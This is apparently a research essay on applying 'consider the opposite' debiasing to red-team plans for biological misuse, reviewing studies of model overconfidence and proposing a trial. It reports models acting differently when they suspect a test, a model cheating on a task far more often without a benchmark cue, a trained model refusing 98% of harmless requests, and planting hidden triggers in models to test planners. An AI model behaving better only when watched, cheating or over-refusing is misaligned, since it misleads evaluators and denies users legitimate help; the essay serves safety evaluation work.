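AI models tend to be overconfident on hard questions, much as people are. In one experiment, prompting models to consider why the other side could win made their confidence rise less than usual, but they remained mostly overconfident. Telling the models the true odds worked better, but nobody knows the true odds that a red-team exercise has missed something. None of the models in these studies was planning a red-team exercise, and many were small or are now old.

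In red-teaming, a model can probe another model, as the attackers in the experiment on instructions did, or draft the plan. Companies already use models as attackers. For example, OpenAI mentions automated evaluations with internal red-teaming attackers in its description of GPT-6 Astra. Overconfidence probably matters more when a model drafts the plan. An attacking model that is too sure an attempt will work fails and tries again, but a planning model that is too sure two weeks is long enough may give the head of safety a plan with a serious gap.

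### Are models overconfident?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, from science trivia to legal logic puzzles. The models were 88% confident on average and got 79% right. Like people, they tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

In one set, the researchers varied only the difficulty. The models guessed how old someone would be at death, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, then said how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real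 probability was 92.0%. Finding every serious route to biological misuse is a hard task, so we expect a model that drafts a red-team plan to be too confident in the plan.

Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the questions about age at death, they were 53.5% confident on average and right 54.2% of the time. The other six were 66.5% confident and right 52.8% of the time. Michael and colleagues see a parallel with people who reflect on why they might be wrong, and suggest that prompts encouraging self-criticism could improve calibration further. They did not test this, and no other study from 2026 seems to have tested a consider-the-opposite prompt on models' confidence in their answers, though one may exist because so many papers on the subject are published.

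More reasoning does not always help. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes work by Lacombe and colleagues in which models with larger reasoning budgets became more overconfident, because their accuracy fell sharply while their confidence stayed high.

Models show other human biases too, though not always in a human pattern. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the biased answer to about 1% of the questions on confirmation bias, but to 51% of those on overattribution, which means explaining behaviour by someone's character when circumstances could explain it. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases but made overattribution worse, so a prompt that corrects one bias could aggravate another.

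### Two models that both predict a win

The closest test of considering the opposite is a debating experiment by Prasad and Nguyen (2025), reported in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. Ten models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debated six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, and explained the figure.

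Only one side can win, so the two figures should add up to 100 and average 50. This let the researchers measure overconfidence without deciding who had won, which was useful because their AI judges often disagreed. The table shows the average stated chance of winning after each speech.

| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model, with no extra prompt | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
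| Copies, after learning that the odds were 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Copies, with a prompt to consider both sides | 67.0% | 68.2% | 70.1% |

In 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides ended up more than 75% sure of winning. A model might have good reason to think it was better than its opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. Average confidence still began at 64% and rose to 75%. In another version, they told the models, falsely, that their opponent was a highly skilled debater. Confidence again began at 64% but rose by less.

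The prompt in the last row asked each model to think about why it would win and why its opponent could. Confidence rose by 3 points over the debate, compared with 11 points without the prompt. Prasad and Nguyen present this as a promising remedy, but the models' opening confidence was slightly higher with the prompt than without it. By the end, the models were about 20 points too confident with the prompt and 25 points too confident without it, a reduction of about a fifth. Telling the models the odds reduced the final error by nearly three-quarters.

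Asking for reasons on both sides may have weakened the prompt. In the quiz experiments, people who wrote one reason for each side did not clearly improve either. Asking only why the opponent could win might have worked better, but the researchers did not test this. A second prompt, which had the models consider the debate from another perspective, was less effective, with confidence starting at 71% and rising by 5.7 points.

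Some of the models may also have stated high confidence because they had to argue for a side in a debate. A model that drafts a red-team plan has no opponent to beat, so its confidence might follow a different pattern.

### Does a written warning help?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure whether models favour good outcomes when they make forecasts. They gave 16 models 60 uncertain situations, such as a student about to take an exam. Each model estimated the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. With both as percentages, the score is

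skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

A model whose two estimates add up to 100 scores 0. The researchers call positive scores optimistic and negative scores pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

We don't think the formula justifies these labels. It is equivalent to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two estimates doesn't change the score. A model that gives the safeguards a 70% chance of holding and a 45% chance of failing has a skew of +15. So does a model with those two estimates reversed, though its estimates are clearly more pessimistic. Estimates of 99% for holding and 1% for failing give a skew of 0, however weak the safeguards are.

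The benchmark does show that models give inconsistent probabilities, usually with success and failure adding up to more than 100%. GPT-5.4 mini's estimates averaged about 57% for success and about 56% for failure. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that this model inflates both estimates. A head of safety who asks such a model how likely the safeguards are to hold will get a more reassuring answer than one who asks how likely they are to fail and subtracts that figure from 100%.

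The researchers tested a written warning on one model, GPT-5.4, telling it that AI systems are often too optimistic and asking it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which they describe as removing about a third of its skew of 10. This comparison is doubtful, because a skew of 10 means that a model's estimates of success and failure average 55%, so the 49.5% must come from a different set of answers. The warning apparently lowered the estimates somewhat, but how much of the skew it removed is unclear.

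A warning differs from considering the opposite because it tells the model which way to move its estimate, and the model can comply without coming up with any reasons. Specific information had a much larger effect. The researchers added one sentence of good or bad news to each situation, for example that a start-up's founder had ten years of experience in the industry or had never worked on a start-up. Estimates after good and bad news differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet. Some of this difference is surely justified, since experience matters. Still, the result suggests that a concrete objection to a plan might change a model's estimate more than general advice to be less optimistic.

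When a situation included the odds, every model repeated them and the skew disappeared. This result agrees with the debate experiment, but repeating a number from the prompt is much easier than estimating one.

### Listing harms before answering

*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt that resembles a premortem. Before answering a request, the model lists ways its answer could do harm, explains the consequences and sets limits to prevent them. The researchers tried this on 2,652 requests that would breach professional ethics in finance, law or medicine, and AI judges rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the average rating for three small open models.

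| Prompt | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 3.22 |
| Reason step by step | 3.21 |
| Follow an explicit safety instruction | 2.62 |
| List possible harms first | 2.19 |

Step-by-step reasoning made no difference, so extra reasoning alone does not explain why listing harms helped. A specific procedure also worked better than a general instruction to be safe, much as people were less biased when told to consider the opposite than when told to be fair.

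It is less clear whether the model has to list harms. The researchers trained two copies of a model on the same 23,063 requests, one to list possible harms before answering and the other to list positive goals. Both gave safe answers to every harmful request in the test, and the copy that listed goals had a slightly lower average harmfulness (1.01 compared with 1.23). But both copies refused 98% of the harmless requests in another test. A model that refuses nearly everything will look safe whatever it lists first, so the comparison could not show an advantage for either kind of list.

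The researchers did not compare harms with goals using prompts alone. That comparison would have served the same purpose as the group in the quiz experiments that wrote supporting reasons. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from looking for problems and how much from having a structure to follow.

*InvThink* also measured whether answers were harmless, which is different from whether a plan is good or a model's confidence is justified. The technique could even be a drawback for an attacking model, because a red team needs a model that will attempt the harmful task, and one that begins by listing harms may refuse.

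### First attempts and a preference for their own work

Evidence about newer models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models had met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and preferred their own output to better work by people.

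Planning a research project is a lot like planning a red-team exercise. If a model sticks to its first draft, the final plan will lack whatever the draft left out. The model's opinion would also be weak evidence that its plan is better than a biologist's. These results concern the quality of the models' work and judgement, so they don't measure how well calibrated the models were.

Part of the problem may be that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer, and asked how confident they were that the answer was right. The answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own in one version and as the user's in the other. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, it was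 18 points higher on average when the same answer appeared as their own.

Attributing the answers to the user improved the calibration of all six models. However, the researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved calibration. The experiment therefore does not show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

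This remedy can be tried on a model by starting a new conversation and presenting the plan as somebody else's. It can't be tried on the head of safety, who knows who wrote the plan. The new conversation would hide the plan's origin from the model, but the model might still prefer the kind of plan it tends to write. A different model or a biologist would probably be a better critic.

### Why the human explanation may not apply

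Considering the opposite seems to work on people by making them look for contrary reasons they had neglected. It would work the same way on a model only if the model's overconfidence also came from neglecting such reasons.

Much of the overconfidence in models seems to come from how companies train them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, measuring confidence by the probability a model assigned to each answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 6 percentage points in the original models to 22 in the chat versions, even though the chat versions got more answers right. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may prefer answers that sound confident, and that training on people's ratings may teach models to express more confidence. If so, a model could be overconfident without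 having overlooked any contrary evidence, and listing contrary evidence would not remove the cause.

The debates don't fit the human explanation very well either. When a model stated its confidence after the opening speeches, it had seen only its own side's arguments. After the closing speeches, it had seen three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's. If the models had been overconfident only because they were missing the other side's arguments, their confidence should have fallen as they read those arguments, but it rose in both later rounds.

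We also can't assume that the reasons a model writes down determine the confidence it states. Some of the private explanations included an explicit estimate of the model's chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen found that 9% to 20% of these estimates, depending on the version of the debate, did not match the confidence the model officially reported. A planning model could likewise write an excellent objection and then report the same confidence as before.

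The technique could still work on models through a different mechanism. Whatever a model writes becomes part of the text from which it generates its next words, so a strong objection can change the answer that follows. If so, the size of the effect in people is a poor guide to its size in models. The effect may also vary a lot between models. Cho and Koshiyama found that chat training raised the skew of all four Llama models they tested and lowered that of all five Qwen models.

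### Twenty objections without the sense of difficulty

Long lists of contrary reasons may backfire with people, supposedly because the later reasons are hard to find. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each small piece of text it generates, so its twentieth objection to a plan need not take more computation than its second. There is also no good evidence that a model has a feeling of difficulty from which it could draw the wrong conclusion. We therefore don't expect this kind of backfire in a model. A model trained on human writing might still imitate a person who has run out of doubts, but none of these studies tested that.

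Long lists may cause other problems. Kim and colleagues asked models of different sizes for one to 11 lines of reasoning about possible harms. Medium-sized models gave safer answers as the number rose to about seven. The largest models did best with a moderate number and slightly worse with more. The researchers suggest that many considerations may contradict one another and make the decision less clear. This slightly resembles the backfire in humans, but the explanation is different, and the experiment measured the safety of answers, not confidence.

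A model does have one clear advantage over a head of safety with no laboratory experience, because it may know enough biology to point out a practical skill that nobody tested. This advantage is smaller if the same model also carries out the attacks, because an idea missing from the plan is likely to be missing from the attacks too.

Because models produce objections so easily, the company also loses some useful information. If a biologist struggles to think of an eighth way the safeguards could fail, the company learns something about the biologist's knowledge, and perhaps about the safeguards. A model asked for 20 objections will usually supply 20, even if only six are any good, and the head of safety then has to work out which six. Implausible alternatives did little to sway the baseball fans, and reading 14 weak objections might similarly lead the head of safety to decide that the plan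 is sound.

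## How would it be applied to a red-team plan, and how could it be tested?

The head of safety could work through the biological-misuse plan in an afternoon and would probably find several specific things to change. Finding out whether those changes would improve the exercise is much harder. If the benefit is as small as the average for debiasing training, a trial would need about 232 plans in each group to detect it. The probabilities in the worked example are invented, but the reasons for doubt come from published evidence.

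### A judgement that could turn out to be wrong

The plan gives six biologists, each playing an attacker with an undergraduate degree, two weeks to get a usable protocol. The head of safety first writes down what they will conclude if all six fail: "A clean result means that the model gives no meaningful help to an attacker." The head of safety is 95% sure of this.

"Meaningful help" is too vague to check. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring help as a ratio:

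*U* = success rate with the model / success rate without it.

A *U* of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a *U* of 2 means it doubles people's chance of success. When nobody can succeed without the model, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat any success with the model as a reason for the closest scrutiny. The head of safety decides that doubling the chance of success compared with an ordinary web search counts as meaningful.

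Some developers already write down judgements of this kind. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the part on models that act against their developer's wishes lists numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient", and then ways the assessment could be wrong. The headings use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". A numerical probability would be more useful, because readers may disagree about what "unlikely" means and nobody can check whether it is well calibrated.

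On the earlier assumptions, including a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, a clean result justifies 95% confidence only if the biologists would catch a dangerous model about 79% of the time. The head of safety can now ask the more concrete question of whether six people would catch about four out of five dangerous models in two weeks.

### Three reasons a clean result could mislead

The opposite of the judgement is "All six biologists fail, and the model still gives an attacker meaningful help." The head of safety supposes this is true and writes down two or three reasons why it might be.

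**"Someone with more training could get more out of the model."** A head of safety who expects a clean result could cite the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without their safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

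This is useful evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but it does not rule out a doubling. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate from all five tasks was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also doesn't show what newer models can do or what skilled users can do with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Novices gained more on computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But answering questions about biology differs from doing laboratory work, and both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more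 helpful than any single AI model.

The more serious gap in the plan may be that it leaves out skilled users. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the model tended to reassure people that practical obstacles were not a problem until somebody challenged it, and people who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. A biologist who pretends to be an undergraduate may hold back this skill.

The evidence on how much Mythos 5.2 helps skilled users is mixed. Mowshowitz quotes its system card, which reports that 13 of 16 participants in one research scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. These are participants' impressions, and graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of test would detect a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

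**"The model could help a lot without supplying a whole protocol."** In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, even though it did no better at completing the core tasks. Under the rule set by the head of safety, a tester who gets most of a protocol counts the same as one who gets none of it.

The plan also has no comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-team reports rarely measure what the same people could have done with a web search. Without that comparison, the head of safety can't calculate *U*. The error could be in either direction, since a tester might also obtain a protocol that was just as easy to find online.

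**"The model may behave better because it suspects a test."** Anthropic says such suspicion makes Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic's investigators, who could examine the model's internal workings, linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of the conversations they audited, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for saying almost nothing about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

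One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that invited cheating. When the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version (57% and 53%). The blogger calls the work very tentative, and the experiment measured cheating, not help with biology.

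If suspicion reduced harmful answers about biology by the same proportion, an attempt with a 1% chance of success in ordinary use would have only about a 0.2% chance in the exercise. The probability that 300 independent attempts would all fail would then be about 54%, compared with 5% if the model behaved normally.

There are also reasons to give this possibility less weight. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects" in an earlier model, Sonnet 5. The effect should also depend on which safeguard blocks a request. In Fable 5.2, separate filters block most biology research requests, and an older model answers instead. Whether the main model detects a test should matter less for those requests.

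### What the head of safety doesn't know

The head of safety lists unknowns separately from the reasons. One unknown is how much the current model would help a novice in a real laboratory, since the large trial used models that are now more than a year old. Another is whether the model answers questions about biology differently when it suspects it is being tested.

A third question is which version an attacker would have. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos. A clean result with one version would not automatically apply to the other, and it might not apply to the next release. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust.

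The head of safety also doesn't know how much the result depends on who the testers are. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. If experts can differ this much, six other biologists might have produced a different result.

### Turning doubts into changes

A list of reasons for doubt is of little use if the plan stays the same, so for each reason the head of safety has to change who or what the exercise covers, what resources the testers have, or when testing stops and what counts as a clean result. The head of safety can instead reject a reason, but has to write down why.

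| Reason | Change to the plan | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people could get more from the model | Two of the six biologists stop playing undergraduates and use everything they know. One of them gets two months. | Scope and resources |
| Help may stop short of a full protocol | Record the furthest step each tester reaches, and recruit a second group who have only web search. The other testers stop after two weeks only if none has advanced in the last three days. | Resources and stopping rule |
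| The model may suspect a test | Repeat a sample of the attacks in a setting that resembles ordinary use, and compare the answers. | Resources |

An obvious weakness of the comparison group is its small size. Even if none of six people with web search obtained a protocol, at least four of six people with the model would have to obtain one before a standard one-sided test showed a significant difference. The record of steps will give more information. The company could also agree in advance to do more testing if there is any clear gap between the groups, even if it isn't statistically significant. Whoever scores the steps should not know which group a tester was in.

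Making a test look like ordinary use takes work, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool that simulates realistic settings to help with this. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside testers also need access to a model's internals, because its written reasoning may not show that it suspects a test. A developer can easily give its own staff that access, but would have to decide whether to give it to the six biologists' employer.

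### Restating the probability

The head of safety now gives two new probabilities, one for the original plan and one for the revised plan.

| | Chance of catching a dangerous model | Confidence in safety after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, first judgement | 79% | 95% |
| Original plan, after considering the opposite | 50% | 89% |
| Revised plan | 70% | 93% |

The head of safety ends up only two percentage points less confident than at the start, but the revised exercise would catch more of the dangerous models than the original plan. The size of the fall in confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether the technique worked. If the company recorded only the first and last figures, it might conclude that the technique had little effect.

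The 93% is also provisional, because it assumes that the company makes the changes and that they work. Filling in a table of fixes could restore the head of safety's confidence too soon, as proposing solutions after a premortem may do. The head of safety should give the final probability after the exercise, when they know whether the biologist got two months.

### What the known limits predict for this plan

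If long lists do backfire, asking for ten reasons could leave the head of safety more confident in the original plan. Asking for three instead has no downside, and anyone with a fourth good reason should still write it down.

Lack of knowledge is a greater danger here, because a head of safety without laboratory experience will probably think of few reasons that involve the practical work. Even people who know the field can be wrong about that work. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group to complete the core tasks, almost three times the actual figure. They had also expected growing cells to be difficult, but 55% of that group managed it. The company should also ask more than one biologist for reasons.

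Suppose the company also wants to know how many serious routes to misuse will remain after the exercise, and the head of safety's 90% range is zero to two. Considering the opposite will probably leave the range unchanged or raise its upper limit to three. The company should not treat either upper limit as the worst case.

Someone who has not followed the research may find it far-fetched that the model suspects a test. If they write the possibility down as an exercise, they might find it unconvincing and become surer of the plan. Showing them conversations in which their own model mentions that it may be in a test would probably help more. They could then judge the possibility on evidence, and might still reasonably decide that it matters little for a product that relies on filters.

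The plan could also become too cautious. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed before the laboratory trial predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The trial found no significant difference. A planner who doubted such a large effect would have been closer to the result than the forecasters were, and pressing that planner for contrary reasons could have made their judgement worse.

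Two months of a biologist's time might be better spent on a different threat, and delaying a model out of caution also delays its benefits. The head of safety should therefore look for evidence against a reason as well as evidence for it. The laboratory trial provides some evidence of each kind.

Since the average effect of debiasing is small, many planners would probably write sensible reasons and then make only minor changes. The company could guard against this by having someone else check that each reason led to a change or a written rejection. That person needs the authority to send the plan back.

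### Deadlines, money and harms nobody can name

Considering the opposite can correct a mistaken belief, but some bad plans have other causes. A head of safety may know that two weeks is too short and still have no more time. When METR (2026) assessed the AI research abilities of Mythos 5.1, it could use the model for ten business days. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Outside testers with that schedule could list good reasons for a two-month exercise and still be unable to run one.

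Some evidence takes longer to collect than the time between a company's model releases. By the time participants in the laboratory trial finished in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had already released newer models, and the results did not appear until February 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to *U*, then estimating *U* for each new model from its scores and running trials with people only occasionally or when the estimate is worrying. This would be faster, but the estimate could be wrong when a new model differs from the old ones, which is when the company most needs it to be accurate.

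If a clean result means that the company can release a product, commercial interest may lead the head of safety to choose the most convenient of several defensible plans. Asking for contrary reasons could make this more visible, because colleagues could see which reasons the head of safety rejected, but it would not make rejecting them less profitable. CSET discusses making companies liable for the harm their models cause, which would change the incentive, but points out that such harm is hard to quantify.

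People also cannot give reasons involving a harm that none of them can imagine. Accounts of past failures may help with harms that are merely unfamiliar. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tested a system that searches 2,034 AI incidents for ones relevant to a new product. The 21 participants seemed to consider a broader range of risks after using it, but their diagrams and comments are only suggestive evidence. A database of past incidents also cannot contain a kind of harm that has never happened.

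CSET suggests another partial remedy: releasing a model to a small group of users first to see what they do with it. This could reveal uses that no planner had considered. It is a poor way to discover catastrophic misuse, because even one serious case would be too many, and a small group of willing users is unlikely to include a determined attacker.

### A trial with planted flaws

To test the technique, researchers could recruit people who plan red-team exercises and give each of them the same description of a model, the same budget of testers' hours and an hour to draft a plan. They would then randomly assign the planners to three groups, each with another half-hour to revise the draft:

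- One group would write two or three reasons why a clean result from their plan could mislead, then revise it.
- Another would revise it after a request to be as objective and unbiased as possible.
- The third would revise it with no further instruction.

The third group is necessary because a second look alone might improve a plan. The group asked to be objective would show whether coming up with contrary reasons helps more than a reminder to be careful. The first group should not also list unknowns, because then the researchers couldn't tell which exercise had helped.

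In a real model, nobody knows how many flaws a red team has missed. Researchers can get around this by planting flaws themselves. For example, they could train a model to protect a harmless secret, such as a fictional recipe, and then train it to reveal the secret after a long conversation, to a user who shows specialist knowledge, or only when nothing suggests that it is being tested. The planners would know that the model might have flaws, but not how many or what kind.

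The number of planted flaws should vary between models, and some models should have none. If every model had ten, a planner who always predicted a miss would look accurate without thinking about the plan. Including models with no planted flaws would also show whether the instruction makes people too pessimistic.

A fictional recipe is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend checking such stand-ins before relying on them, for instance by requiring that results on a stand-in explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. For this trial, the researchers could check whether plans that uncover planted flaws also uncover flaws that earlier red teams found in real models.

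The trial would need three outcomes, because a better plan and a better-calibrated planner are different things.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What an improvement would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws within scope | Judges who don't know the planner's group count the planted flaws that the plan could uncover | Better framing |
| Flaws found | Testers who don't know the group carry out the plan | A more effective exercise |
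| Calibration about misses | After seeing the results, planners state the probability that the exercise missed a planted flaw, and researchers calculate Brier scores | More accurate confidence |

Suppose planners in one group estimate, on average, a 30% chance that their exercise will miss something, and 60% of the exercises do. They are overconfident by 30 points. If the instruction raises the average estimate to 50% but brings no more flaws within scope, it has made the planners more realistic without improving the framing of their plans. Better estimates could still help a company decide whether to release a model.

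Flaws within scope should be the main outcome because they are the most direct measure of framing, and judges can score them without running the exercise. Carrying out 696 plans like the head of safety's, with six testers spending two weeks on each, would take about 160 person-years. Researchers could instead make the exercises much shorter, or have AI attackers carry out every plan and people carry out a random sample. The second option would also show whether AI and human testers benefit from the same plans.

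### How many plans would it take?

For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation for the number of plans needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. For 95% power, 1.645 replaces 0.84.

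| Effect (*d*) | Plans per group, 80% power | Plans per group, 95% power | Total for three groups, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 232 | 384 | 696 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 104 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 41 | 75 |

A trial with 25 plans in each group would probably not detect an effect even if considering the opposite worked. Debiasing training improves results by 0.26 standard deviations on average. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large, and nothing in the evidence on considering the opposite suggests that a short written prompt would have a large effect on the quality of red-team plans. The trial's 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.55 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so even a result of exactly zero would be compatible with a benefit twice the average for debiasing training.

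Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for studies of dangerous capabilities, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Similar reasoning applies here. A company that wrongly adopts the technique wastes an hour or two of planning, which is a smaller loss than wrongly rejecting a quick way to catch mistakes.

They also advise against reporting "no significant difference" as if it showed there was no effect. The better method is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the true effect is smaller than that. If the instruction had no effect, about 253 plans per group would give an 80% chance of showing that the effect was smaller than 0.26 in either direction.

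It might be impossible to recruit 696 people who plan red-team exercises for frontier models, since few companies build such models. Scoring the first drafts would help. If *r* is the correlation between the scores of first drafts and revised plans, adjusting for the first drafts reduces the required number to

*n* × (1 − *r*²).

With a correlation of 0.7, the number of plans needed per group falls from 232 to about 118. Researchers could also recruit people who test ordinary software for security flaws, but the results would then apply less directly to frontier companies.

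The laboratory trial shows why a pilot should come first. Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power, but the tasks were so hard that hardly anyone finished. Planted flaws could cause the same problem, because a flaw that every plan covers, or that no plan covers, can't be used to tell whether the instruction made a difference.

Planners in a trial would also have less at stake than our head of safety. To make the trial more realistic, researchers could promise half of each group a bonus if their exercise finds no flaws. If considering the opposite helped only the planners without a bonus, a company would have good reason to doubt that the method would help its own staff. But detecting that difference would take a much larger trial. Even a very large trial could not measure how well planners anticipate harms that nobody can name, because researchers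 can only plant flaws they have thought of.
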